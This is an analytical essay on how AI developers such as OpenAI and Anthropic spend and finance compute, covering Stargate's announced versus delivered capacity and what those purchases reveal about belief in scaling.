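### What OpenAI used its compute for

The most detailed breakdown of a leading developer's compute spending is Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024, which relies on press reports. OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference (serving customers) and $1 billion on research compute, whose cost it spreads over several years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total research and development compute that year was about $5 billion, nearly three times its spending on inference.

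Very little of the $5 billion went to the training runs that produced released models. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run of GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million, or 8% of the total, and concludes that most of OpenAI's compute that year went to experiments. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds the same pattern at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their costs when they went public.

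The usual contrast between training and serving leaves out experiments, the largest item. Spending on experiments is a bet on research, but a company can value them highly without expecting much from a training run several times larger than its last one. For example, GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

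That $9 billion is a projection and the newest figure for OpenAI's research compute. According to its 2025 accounts, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion, and it spent $2.60 for every dollar it took in. Payments from existing customers cannot justify that budget. Serving customers might still explain a good part of it, because most ChatGPT users pay nothing and OpenAI may hope to earn money from them later. But OpenAI was missing its internal revenue targets in June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), which makes it harder to attribute the company's continued buying to customers alone.

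### Anthropic's costs

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must file in the United States before selling shares to the public, appeared on 26 October. An amendment a week later added figures for the third quarter. The table's figures are in billions of dollars. First-half costs come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and second-quarter costs come from Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). The rest come from Sacra's *Anthropic* or from subtraction.

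| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 0.50 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.68 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 1.40 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 11.6 | 5.6 | 2.08 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 17.0 | 9.9 | 1.72 |

The cost column combines research and serving, but Epoch AI splits the 2025 total into $4.1 billion for training models and $2.7 billion for inference, based on December 2025 reports in The Information. Subtracting the filing's figure for the first nine months would leave $2.4 billion for fourth-quarter compute, a plausible increase from $2 billion in the third quarter.

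In 2025, Anthropic had about $1.8 billion left from sales after the cost of serving customers, and it spent more than twice that on research compute. Investors covered the difference, and existing demand can't explain why Anthropic wanted to spend the extra money.

In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was 13 times what it had been a year earlier, while its compute costs were 4.3 times as high. Compute for research and serving together cost 57 cents per dollar of revenue in that period, whereas research compute alone had cost about 91 cents per dollar in 2025. Spending on research compute therefore grew more slowly than revenue, however the 57 cents was split between research and serving.

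The third-quarter costs include $5 billion of compute under short-term contracts, just over half the total. In the amendment, Anthropic says this compute "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Paying extra to get chips right away shows that Anthropic needs them urgently, either to serve customers or for research. It is almost no evidence of what Anthropic thinks compute will do for its models in 2029, because the contracts will have ended by then.

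Longer contracts require a forecast, but a forecast for the coming year need not involve better models. Anthropic had promised to pay $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September, while customers had contracted to provide only $13.8 billion of revenue. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that most customers pay by usage and can leave at any time. At the third quarter's ratio of revenue to compute, $69.8 billion of compute would correspond to $120 billion of revenue. That is 50% above the annual rate of $80 billion that Sacra estimates for the end of October, and revenue had just grown by almost 50% in a single quarter. A company that expected its recent growth to continue for a few more months could sign for this much without any opinion about scaling. Anthropic's total commitments, which run to 2045, are harder to explain this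 way.

### Why a chip's purpose is hard to see

Most AI chips can both train and serve models. Anthropic has spent years on software that moves work between chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to Forlini, so a rack that serves customers in the afternoon could run experiments at night. A developer's choice of supplier doesn't show which use it plans. 22V Research (2026) expects custom chips from Broadcom to make up more than 70% of Anthropic's computing fleet by the end of the decade, but Google uses the chips that Broadcom helps it make for both training and serving.

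RL makes training and serving even harder to tell apart, because much of an RL run is inference. A developer's use of its own models has the same effect. When Claude writes code for an Anthropic experiment, the chips do the same work as they would for a paying customer, but the purpose is research. This internal use may soon become large. Anthropic warns in the amended filing that it may "imminently" reach the point where, by its own definition, AI has dramatically accelerated progress. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's business plan as centered on AI that improves AI.

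Spending is also an imperfect measure of research. Epoch AI notes that experiments tend to use chips less fully than a final training run does, so the same spending can pay for fewer calculations.

### Amodei's model of the split

The split may also be weak evidence of what a developer wanted. In his interview with Patel, Amodei described a simplified company that must buy compute a year or two before it knows how many customers it will have. It spends $100 billion a year on compute and plans to use half for serving customers and half for research. The $50 billion spent on serving supports $150 billion of revenue, and the company makes a $50 billion profit.

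If customers want less than expected, the company gives the spare chips to research and may lose money. If they want more, it moves chips from research to serving customers, and profits rise. The middle row below is Amodei's example, and the other rows apply his ratio of three dollars of revenue for each dollar spent on serving.

| Revenue | Compute for serving | Compute left for research | Profit |
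|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 30 | 70 | −10 |
| 150 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 210 | 70 | 30 | 110 |

The companies in the top and bottom rows bought the same amount of compute, but the one in the top row spent 70% of it on research because it found fewer customers. Its larger research share therefore isn't evidence of unusual faith in scaling. "You decide the amount of compute first," Amodei said, and demand then determines the split. Demand doesn't fix the split completely, because a developer short of chips can buy more at the last minute, as Anthropic did in the third quarter. The size of the original order is better evidence of belief than the split, but it reflects a sales forecast as well as a research plan.

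Patel asked why a company that expected such rapid progress would devote only half its compute to research. Amodei answered that returns to research compute are logarithmic, meaning each doubling adds about the same amount of capability. Raising research spending from $50 billion to $70 billion would give the next model 1.4 times the compute, which would cut the reducible loss by less than 2% on the 2020 scaling curve. Spending the same $20 billion on serving customers would bring in $60 billion, provided there was enough demand.

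With logarithmic returns, the capability gained from the next dollar of research is inversely proportional to what the company already spends, so a dollar adds ten times as much at $5 billion a year as at $50 billion. This explains why a developer would avoid devoting 5% or 95% of its compute to research, but not why it would choose half. Amodei called the 50% a stylized figure and said it was not exactly Anthropic's target. The best share depends on how much a better model is worth, which grows with the business, because a company with twice the customers earns about twice as much from the same improvement. A developer whose view of returns never changed would therefore tend to increase research in step with revenue.

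Amodei is one of the firmest believers in scaling, yet he defends spending only half on research, so a moderate research share is not a sign of doubt. He added that he was describing diminishing returns once a company is already spending $50 billion a year. Patel replied that even diminishing returns could be high if the result is a system as capable as a human genius, but he immediately went on to ask a broader question about profit, and Amodei answered that question instead. Amodei has a separate reason for limiting total spending: a company that buys too early could go bankrupt.

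His ratio can be applied to Anthropic's actual bills. If each dollar spent on serving supported three dollars of revenue, serving cost about $11 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and research took the other 41% of compute spending. Research's share would be 53% in the first quarter, 31% in the second and 43% in the third. His model predicts such a dip when demand outruns supply, and the second quarter was the one in which Anthropic made an operating profit. But these shares depend heavily on the ratio. At two dollars of revenue per dollar of serving, research gets 12% of the nine-month total, and at four dollars it gets 56%.

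### Purchases that would tell the explanations apart

If a developer let research grow faster than revenue, that would suggest a motive beyond serving customers, which could be an expectation that the returns to research will rise. At Anthropic, research grew more slowly than revenue in 2026. The same seems to be true of OpenAI in 2025, when R&D compute rose by about 80% while revenue more than tripled from around $4 billion in 2024. By this measure, neither company shows a growing belief in scaling. However, both started with research budgets larger than their sales could support, so the slower growth is compatible with a belief that was strong all along.

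The design of a site can reveal more about what it is for. In pretraining, many thousands of chips each work on part of a batch and must combine their results before the next step, so one slow connection delays them all. Builders therefore put the chips on a single very fast network. Serving customers doesn't require such a network, because each request occupies at most a few racks and the next can go to another building. Suppose a site costs 100 without a network for one giant run, and the network adds 10 and earns 40 only if scaling continues. Adding the network is then worthwhile if the chance that scaling continues is above 25%, however much customers pay for the rest of the site. Only the spending on the network is evidence that the builder believes in larger training runs, because the other 100 could be for serving customers.

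Some companies do pay the extra cost. Microsoft put the racks at its Fairwater site in Wisconsin on two floors to shorten the connections between them, and linked the site to another in Atlanta so that a single training job could use both. It did this while it had more cloud customers than it could serve.

The Colossus complex in Memphis is a clearer case. Elon Musk's xAI built the first part in 2024, connecting 100,000 Nvidia chips on one network to train its Grok models. xAI had few paying customers then, so existing demand does not explain the project well. A company that expected large training runs to be worthwhile would choose this design, but xAI may also have chosen it to catch up with OpenAI.

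Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. If a Blackwell chip does about 2.5 times the work of an H100, a gigawatt site full of Blackwells could finish a 10²⁶-operation run in around two days. A three-month run there would use more than 40 times as much compute. A developer that wants a gigawatt of chips on one network is therefore either planning training runs far larger than those models needed or paying for a connection it will seldom use fully.

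Between May and October 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029 from SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Colossus, in Memphis, accounts for about $15 billion a year of that. xAI bought chips to train Grok, but Anthropic may now be using them to serve Claude's customers. It could just as well be using them to train Claude, since the building looks the same in either case.

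A company convinced that more compute would make its own models much better would be reluctant to rent scarce chips to a competitor. SpaceX decided that, for these chips at least, Anthropic's money was worth more than what Grok would gain from them. SpaceX might still believe in scaling if it is renting out older chips and using the income to buy newer ones. The deal also makes the next site of this kind weaker evidence that its developer believes in scaling. In 2024, xAI could not have been sure that anyone would take over its cluster if Grok failed to improve. A company building one now knows it might find a tenant, so it needs less confidence in its own models to go ahead.

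## Stargate: announcements, leases and what was delivered

OpenAI has announced far more capacity than it can use today, and owns very little of that capacity. Its data center program, Stargate, is therefore a good test of how much announcements reveal about a developer's belief in returns to compute. Outsiders can compare nearly two years of announcements with the contracts that followed and with satellite images of the sites.

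### From the White House to Abilene

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, launched Stargate at the White House on 21 January 2025, beside President Donald Trump, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank and Larry Ellison of Oracle (Nolan, 2025, *What is the 'Stargate' AI project?*). *Announcing The Stargate Project* (OpenAI, 2025) described a new company that "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years" and would begin deploying $100 billion immediately. SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, were to supply the first equity, and some of their agreements were still unfinished. The announcement gave no figure in gigawatts, but by October *Expanding Stargate to Michigan* (OpenAI, 2025) called the plan a "$500 billion, 10-gigawatt commitment".

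Elon Musk, who ran the rival developer xAI and was suing OpenAI, wrote within hours that the partners didn't have the money and that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. Altman replied that this was wrong and invited him to visit the first site. Satya Nadella, asked about the dispute on television, vouched only for the $80 billion Microsoft planned to spend that year. Musk had reason to belittle the project, but the partners never published evidence that they had even the $100 billion. Since then, the money has come site by site, mostly from companies building for OpenAI as a future tenant or customer.

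The site Altman had in mind was in Abilene, Texas, where builders had started clearing land in May 2024, almost eight months before the launch. The developer Crusoe built the campus and Oracle owns the chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* tracks the campus's progress using satellite images, permits and company statements. One building was running by late September 2025 and a second by December, each with about 103 megawatts for computing equipment. Oracle told analysts in September 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, or 618 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that the last two began operating around 1 November, bringing the site to 824 megawatts at a capital cost of $31.2 billion.

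Even careful observers can overestimate how much capacity is running. In April, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimated that four buildings were operational. Five days later, Oracle said that 200 megawatts were operational, which is only two buildings, and Epoch AI moved its date for the other two to May.

The announced total kept growing. In July 2025 OpenAI and Oracle agreed to invest more than $300 billion in 4.5 gigawatts of new capacity, according to Bisnow's *OpenAI Identifies 5 New Data Center Sites For $500B Stargate Venture*. Data Center Frontier's *Scaling Stargate* puts the plan at nearly 7 gigawatts and over $400 billion after OpenAI named five more sites that September. In October the Michigan campus raised the total above 8 gigawatts and $450 billion, and OpenAI said the plan was ahead of schedule. Epoch AI estimates that only one building was running at the time, with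 a little over 1% of the planned capacity.

OpenAI had planned to expand the Abilene campus to 2.1 gigawatts, but by April 2026 it had decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere. ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026), a Russian summary of an American trade report, attributes the change to financing difficulties and revised demand forecasts, and adds that projects in Britain and Norway had faltered. Microsoft took 900 megawatts next door to the Abilene campus, so there was still demand for data centers in that part of Texas.

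### Did OpenAI lower its spending target?

OpenAI has given very different totals to different listeners.

| When | Amount | Period | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $500 billion | Four years | Public |
| September 2025 | Over $150 billion | 2025–2030 | Investors |
| November 2025 | About $1.4 trillion | About eight years | Public |
| February 2026 | About $600 billion | To 2030 | Investors |
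| July 2026 | $856 billion | To 2030 | Investors |

The January figure is what several companies together would invest in Stargate, while the others concern OpenAI's own spending. Fortune (2025) relayed the September forecast of computing costs from The Information. That forecast was about half the size of the Oracle agreement OpenAI had announced in July, though some of Oracle's bills will come due after 2030. Altman gave the $1.4 trillion total, for roughly 30 gigawatts, in the autumn. The total seems to have combined signed contracts with much looser arrangements, such as a letter of intent for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Nvidia warned its shareholders that November that it might never reach a final agreement with OpenAI.

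In February, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion by 2030, less than half the earlier $1.4 trillion. The earlier figure covered about eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. If the $600 billion covers 2026 to 2030, the average would be $120 billion a year, about 30% lower.

Doubts about the plan continued into the spring. Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI is ‘strongly positioned,’ says Wedbush’s Dan Ives*, noted that ChatGPT had reportedly missed its goal of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and that people were asking whether revenue could keep up with the $600 billion. OpenAI then raised the total to $856 billion in a July presentation, over 40% more than in February, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Dumitrescu (2026), in *Investițiile uriașe ale OpenAI*, gives 2030 as the end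 date. That averages $171 billion a year, almost the pace of the original $1.4 trillion plan.

OpenAI lowered its target in early 2026, then reversed most of the cut within about five months. According to Stan, OpenAI also lowered its forecast of the cash it would burn to $278 billion in the same presentation. A company can plan to buy more and burn less only if it expects more revenue or lower costs elsewhere. The increase in the target is therefore evidence of optimism about OpenAI's business, but it is weak evidence of whether its researchers had changed their minds about scaling.

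### Renting in Ohio

The partners had presented Stargate as a company that would build data centers with OpenAI's money as well as SoftBank's, but during 2026 OpenAI moved towards renting. The Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES reported in February that delays were pushing OpenAI to look for other cloud suppliers, and in March that it was leasing cloud capacity instead of building. By June OpenAI was close to renting a huge campus in Ohio. *OpenAI reportedly nears 10GW Ohio lease with Nvidia backing* (Hsiao, 2026) described that deal as sealing the change. The shift was smaller than it sounds, because Oracle or SoftBank was already going to own the chips at every American Stargate site.

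OpenAI signed the Ohio lease in August. When it announced the PORTS-Pike project, it said it had secured about 8 gigawatts for computing equipment on the grounds of a former uranium plant in Pike County (OpenAI, 2026). The 10 gigawatts in the headlines is the planned power supply. SB Energy, a developer that SoftBank controls, will build, own and operate the campus and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. The first 800 megawatts, about as much as Abilene has now, should arrive in 2028, and construction should continue until 2032. Nvidia is providing credit support for the land, power and buildings of the initial 4.25 gigawatts. Nelson, in *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease at Nvidia-Backed Data Center Development in Pike County*, cites a *New York Times* estimate that the whole campus could cost as much as $500 billion, the figure once given for all of Stargate.

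OpenAI's acceptance of a long lease suggests belief in returns to compute, since a doubter would have wanted an earlier way out, but it is weaker evidence if OpenAI could not have had a shorter one. A shorter lease may not have been available. According to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026), SB Energy also plans a $33 billion power plant for the site, and a landlord is unlikely to build on that scale for a tenant who could soon leave.

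OpenAI also pays only as the landlord finishes each part, so it owes no rent until 2028 at the earliest. The project still depends on permits, environmental reviews and financing. If those fail, OpenAI will have spent little beyond what it promised the community, which includes $40 million in grants and up to $84 million in credits for its coding tool, Codex. If SB Energy delivers on time, OpenAI will owe rent for 20 years. The lease is therefore much stronger evidence of OpenAI's belief in returns to compute than the January 2025 announcement, but weaker evidence than buying 8 gigawatts of chips would have been.

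OpenAI said it signed because of its long-term needs for training frontier models and growing demand for its products. It didn't say how much of the 8 gigawatts was for each.

### How much capacity exists

The table gives megawatts available to computing equipment at the American sites, except at Lordstown, where the figure is total power. The figures for sites other than Abilene, Lordstown and Pike County come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, *OpenAI Stargate Milam*, *OpenAI Stargate Michigan* and *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin*, and from its November ranking of the largest sites. Epoch AI last updated some of these pages in May or July.

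| Site | Promised | Under contract | Under construction | Operating | Full capacity expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 824 | 824 | – | 824 | Reached around November 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,400 | 0 | Late 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 1,750 | 1,750 | 1,750 | 0 | Late 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 857 | 857 | 857 | 0 | End of 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 988 | 988 | 988 | 0 | End of 2028 |
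| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 902 | 902 | 902 | 0 | End of 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 300 | – | – | 0 | Unknown |
| Pike County, Ohio | 8,000 | 8,000 | – | 0 | 2032 |
| Total | About 15,000 | 14,700 | 5,900 | 824 | |

About 6% of the capacity under contract is operating. The construction column overstates progress because it counts the full planned size of a site once work has begun. In Michigan, the latest pictures showed groundwork for one of three buildings. At Shackelford, steel was going up for three of ten. At Lordstown, workers had cleared some land by April, but Epoch AI could see no large data center. OpenAI did not say how much of the Pike County site was under construction.

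Whether Stargate will meet its original promise depends partly on whether the gigawatts include only power for computing equipment or also power for cooling and other uses. The six sites that Epoch AI tracks in detail add up to 6.7 gigawatts for computing equipment. Epoch AI's April total, which also counts cooling, other uses and the Lordstown site, was over 9 gigawatts. If every site and the first part of Pike County are ready by the end of 2028, OpenAI will have about 7.5 gigawatts for computing equipment within the four years.

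The $500 billion investment is further off. Epoch AI's figures work out to about $38 billion per gigawatt at each site with a published cost. The six sites would cost about $255 billion at that rate, or $370 billion at the roughly $55 billion per gigawatt that Jensen Huang quoted. Pike County could bring the total above $500 billion, but several years late.

The amount of compute may be higher than people expect. Epoch AI expects the New Mexico site to have twice Abilene's power but five times its computing capacity, because it will use newer chips.

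Publicity has also been a poor guide to who would build fastest. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* now ranks Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, first with about 1,037 megawatts, followed by Colossus 2 with about 946 and then Abilene. Epoch AI expects four in five of these estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order could be wrong.

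### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send, binds nobody and can't be checked. *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, models how much such messages can convey. In the model, a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, and the receiver acts on the message. If the two want exactly the same thing, the sender can tell the whole truth. The further their interests diverge, the vaguer the message has to be for the receiver to believe it.

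Suppose the promise of scaling is a number between 0 and 1 that only the developer knows, with every value equally likely. An investor wants to supply funding equal to that number, and the developer always wants 0.1 more. If the investor took precise claims at face value, a developer at 0.5 would claim 0.6, and the investor would learn to discount every figure. The developer can credibly convey only whether the number is above or below 0.3. The investor then supplies 0.65 or 0.15, the midpoints of those ranges. A developer at exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to lie. If the developer instead wanted at least 0.25 more than the investor wants to supply, no message would be believable, and the investor would do best to ignore them all.

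On this model, a careful listener would have taken the $500 billion to mean that OpenAI wanted to build a lot, and would have learned little more from it than from a figure of $300 billion. Real announcements do carry some risk, because a company that misses its targets loses credibility, and investors can sue over false statements made to raise money. That may be why OpenAI has given investors lower figures than Altman has given the public.

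In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence showed that a degree could identify able workers even if it taught them nothing, provided that able people found it easier to get. A signal's cost makes it credible only if the signal costs more for those who lack the quality than for those who have it.

A data center contract can work this way because a company that believes in scaling expects to get its money back. Suppose a project costs 100 and returns 300 if scaling continues. A believer puts the chance of that at 60% and a doubter puts it at 20%. Either would gain 30 from cheaper finance and better terms if others thought it was a believer. The table shows the expected profit for each, including the 30.

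| Action | Believer | Doubter |
|---|---|---|
| Announce the project and sign nothing | 30 | 30 |
| Sign, with the right to cancel for 20 | 142 | 54 |
| Sign a binding contract | 110 | −10 |

Only the binding contract deters the doubter. With a right to cancel, the doubter risks 20 for a one in five chance of gaining 200, which is attractive even without the publicity. If looking like a believer were worth 50 instead of 30, the doubter would also gain 10 from the binding contract, and signing it would no longer be a reliable sign of belief. The Oracle agreement and the Ohio lease probably fall between the last two rows, because OpenAI has signed but its partners could not easily collect if it ran out of money.

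### Investors, suppliers, governments and recruits

OpenAI needs investors more than most companies do. It expects to spend $278 billion more than it takes in between 2026 and 2030, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030*, and it said it would pay for Ohio partly with money from investors. A big plan gives investors a reason to put in large sums. But big totals also frighten them, as the doubts in April showed, and OpenAI quoted them a smaller number than the public had heard. OpenAI needs investors to believe in its growth, whether or not its own staff believe in scaling.

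The evidence that OpenAI was addressing suppliers is more direct. The launch post ended with an appeal to companies in power, land, construction and equipment, and ten days later OpenAI asked for formal proposals from site owners and qualifications from architects and engineers. Turbine and transformer makers need to expect years of orders before they expand their factories, and a $500 billion plan helps persuade them. OpenAI would have this motive only if it thought it would need the capacity, but that need could come from either demand for ChatGPT or a larger training run.

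OpenAI appealed to government just as openly. S&P Global's *SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX commit to $100B for Stargate AI infrastructure* (2025) described the company as taking full advantage of a political publicity frenzy. OpenAI promised hundreds of thousands of American jobs, re-industrialization and a contribution to national security, and said far less about what its AI would be able to do. Washington has since given it practical help. The Ohio campus is partly on federal land, and CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants* reports that officials were promoting a 10-gigawatt data center there before OpenAI became the tenant. Some of the figures in AI announcements therefore come from politicians who have their own reasons to want large numbers. At the local level, Lordstown has banned future data centers, and the Michigan site faced opposition. A company that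 simply wanted cheap land and quick permits would court officials in the same way, so OpenAI's appeals to government don't by themselves show that it believes in returns to compute.

There is less evidence about recruits. AI researchers like to work where they can run large experiments, and Mark Zuckerberg advertised the amount of compute per researcher when he was hiring for Meta's new laboratory in 2025. OpenAI has said that the Ohio site will help it maintain its lead as a research laboratory, which might appeal to the same people, but it did not say this in a recruiting notice. Advertising compute attracts recruits only if they believe that compute matters. An employer could exploit that belief without sharing it, but not for long, because new employees find out within weeks how many chips they can use.

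### Deterring rivals

A developer might also announce a project to discourage competitors. In *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing* (1977), Spence argued that an established company can keep rivals out by building more capacity than it needs, because they expect it to use the spare capacity to push prices down if they enter. In *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1980), Avinash Dixit added that rivals should take this threat seriously only if the established company would still want to carry it out after they had entered.

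Suppose a new competitor must spend 50 to enter the market for AI services. It would earn 80 if the established developer left some of its chips idle, but only 30 if the developer ran them all and drove prices down. The developer would earn 70 by running every chip and 60 by leaving some idle. If the spare chips have no other use, the developer would run them all, and the competitor, expecting to lose 20, would stay out. If the developer could instead sell the spare chips for 20, it would earn 80 by selling them and running the rest, so the competitor would enter. The developer deters the competitor in the first case because it can't recover the money it spent on the spare chips.

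Stargate fits this theory badly. An announcement commits OpenAI to nothing, and even under its contracts, other companies own most of the hardware. Capacity has also been easy to transfer. Microsoft moved in next to the Abilene site after OpenAI dropped its expansion there, and Anthropic became SpaceX's tenant at Colossus. During a shortage, a company that buys a gigawatt of capacity can usually find another to take it over, which limits the buyer's losses but makes its threats less credible.

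There is also little sign that Stargate scared rivals off. The five hyperscalers' capex kept climbing steeply after the launch, although it might have climbed even faster without Stargate. OpenAI and its partners could more plausibly hinder rivals by reserving scarce turbines, grid connections and chips first, but only if they actually place the orders. Doing so would be worthwhile to win customers for existing models, even if training runs had stopped improving them.

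### Why hype doesn't rule out belief

Stargate could have been publicity and Altman could still have believed in scaling, though critics sometimes treat the two as alternatives. A sincere believer would need the same turbines, permits and investors as someone without that belief, and would probably want them sooner. Someone who thought that ten times the compute would produce a far better model might exaggerate freely to get it.

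To apply the likelihood test from revealed belief, suppose that a believer in OpenAI's position would have made a spectacular announcement with probability 0.95, and a doubter with probability 0.8. An observer who started at even odds should then be 54% sure that OpenAI was a believer. These probabilities are guesses, but a large gap between them is hard to justify when the believer and the doubter would need the same help. The publicity therefore barely changes the observer's estimate, and it isn't evidence of doubt either.

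A developer's need for publicity depends on who is paying. Amazon could finance New Carlisle from its own business, so Anthropic got the largest site on Epoch AI's list without having to convince outsiders that someone would pay for it. OpenAI had to find a landlord, a chip owner and a lender for almost every building, so it would have needed a big announcement whether its confidence was just above its threshold or far above it.

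## Who loses the money if the bet fails

A developer that builds with other people's money needs less confidence than one that pays for everything itself. Take again the data center that costs 100 and returns 400 if scaling continues and nothing otherwise. A company paying the full 100 should build if it puts the chance of success above 25%. Now suppose it puts up only 20 and borrows 80, and the lenders have a claim on the data center but on nothing else the company owns. If scaling continues, the company repays 80 and keeps 320. If not, the company loses 20 and the lenders lose 80. Ignoring interest, the company should build if

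320p > 20, or p > 6.25%.

A company that gave scaling a 10% chance of success would expect to gain 12 from the project, but its lenders would lose 72 on average, so the project as a whole would lose 60. An outsider who saw the finished building and assumed that the company would build only if it gave scaling at least a 25% chance would overestimate its confidence by a factor of at least 2.5.

### Risk-shifting

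*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) explains how debt can tempt a company's owners into bad investments, a problem economists call risk-shifting. Suppose a company can spend 100 on a safe project that returns 120, or on a risky one that has a one in five chance of returning 400 and otherwise returns nothing. The risky project returns only 80 on average, so a company using its own money would choose the safe one. If the company instead puts in 20 and borrows 80, the safe project earns it a profit of 20 after repaying the loan. The risky one leaves it with 320 a fifth of the time, or 64 on average, for an expected profit of 44. The owners do better with the risky project, even though it loses money on average, because most of the loss falls on the lenders.

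Jensen and Meckling also pointed out that sensible lenders anticipate this and charge for it. If the lenders in the first example agreed with the company that scaling had a 10% chance, they would need a repayment of 800 to break even. They would refuse to lend, because the data center could not return that much. In general, if both sides put the chance of success at p, the lenders would ask for 80/p, and the company's threshold would go back to 25% because it pays for the risk it passes on. Borrowing therefore weakens the evidence mainly when the lenders are more optimistic than the borrower, or when someone else has promised to repay them. Lenders who put the chance of success at 50% would ask for 160, and the company would build at anything above 8.3%. If a guarantor covered the whole loan, the lenders would have no reason to consider whether scaling will work.

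### Hyperscalers borrow against everything they own

Who loses the money depends less on the size of a company's debt than on what its lenders can claim. If Alphabet sells an ordinary bond and its data centers earn nothing, it has to repay the bond from its advertising revenue. In the example, it would owe the 80 whether or not scaling continued, and its threshold would stay at 25%. Outside investors own most of Hyperion, but Meta still bears much of the risk because of its backstop.

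The US Federal Reserve concluded in its November 2026 financial stability report that strong cash flow had reduced the hyperscalers' need to borrow, at least until 2026, according to a summary by 樊 (2026), *美联储重磅报告*. In September, S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) similarly found that the buildout did not yet have the fragile financing of the dot-com boom. S&P Global saw the main danger as a shift from cash to debt before the investments had proved worthwhile. The five firms had spent $1.1 trillion on capex in five years, and stock analysts expected another $5.3 trillion by 2030.

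By October, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing in 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. 樊 reports that such debt made up about 31% of borrowing by financially strong companies outside the financial sector, up from less than 6%. Seven large technology companies had over $800 billion of debt on their balance sheets by the middle of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that their leases, contracts and guarantees add about $3 trillion and have grown faster than the debt. Much of the $3 trillion consists of contracts that Bloomberg and the *Wall Street Journal* also counted.

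The strain shows first in free cash flow, the money a business brings in minus its capex, and Meta's had turned negative by October. Companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, roughly half of what the four biggest spenders put into capex over the same months. Some of that money will have repaid old debt or gone into reserves. But a company that borrows on this scale is spending more than it can spare, and if its own shareholders still bear the loss, that makes its spending somewhat better evidence that it believes in returns to compute.

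In *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow* (1986), Jensen argued that managers with more cash than good projects tend to invest it badly instead of returning it to shareholders, and that debt restrains them because they have to pay the interest. If he is right, a company that spends its own cash is not necessarily judging carefully. Jessica Wachter's worry that the hyperscalers "just want to invest" is a version of this argument. It applied better to the hyperscalers in 2023, when they had plenty of spare cash, than it does to a company with negative free cash flow.

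### How Anthropic got its Google chips

Anthropic could not have paid for its computers with its own cash. In November 2025, when its annualized sales were less than $9 billion, it announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt financing that buildout, and none of it is an ordinary loan to Anthropic.

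The largest part of the financing pays for racks of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, with a capacity of more than a gigawatt. AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this deal, borrows the money, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic under a five-year agreement. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the debt. Investors led by funds of the asset manager Apollo, with Blackstone and several global banks, committed $34.5 billion. They provide it in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the loan grows roughly in step with the equipment they could seize.

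Broadcom, which helps Google make the chips, provides a backstop for $30 billion of the debt. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange for someone to buy the racks. If the sale raises too little, Broadcom pays the protected lenders the difference, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. Epoch AI gives these terms for the three tranches, or layers, of debt:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Place in line | Broadcom backstop |
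|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | Ahead of B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Ahead of B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Last | No |

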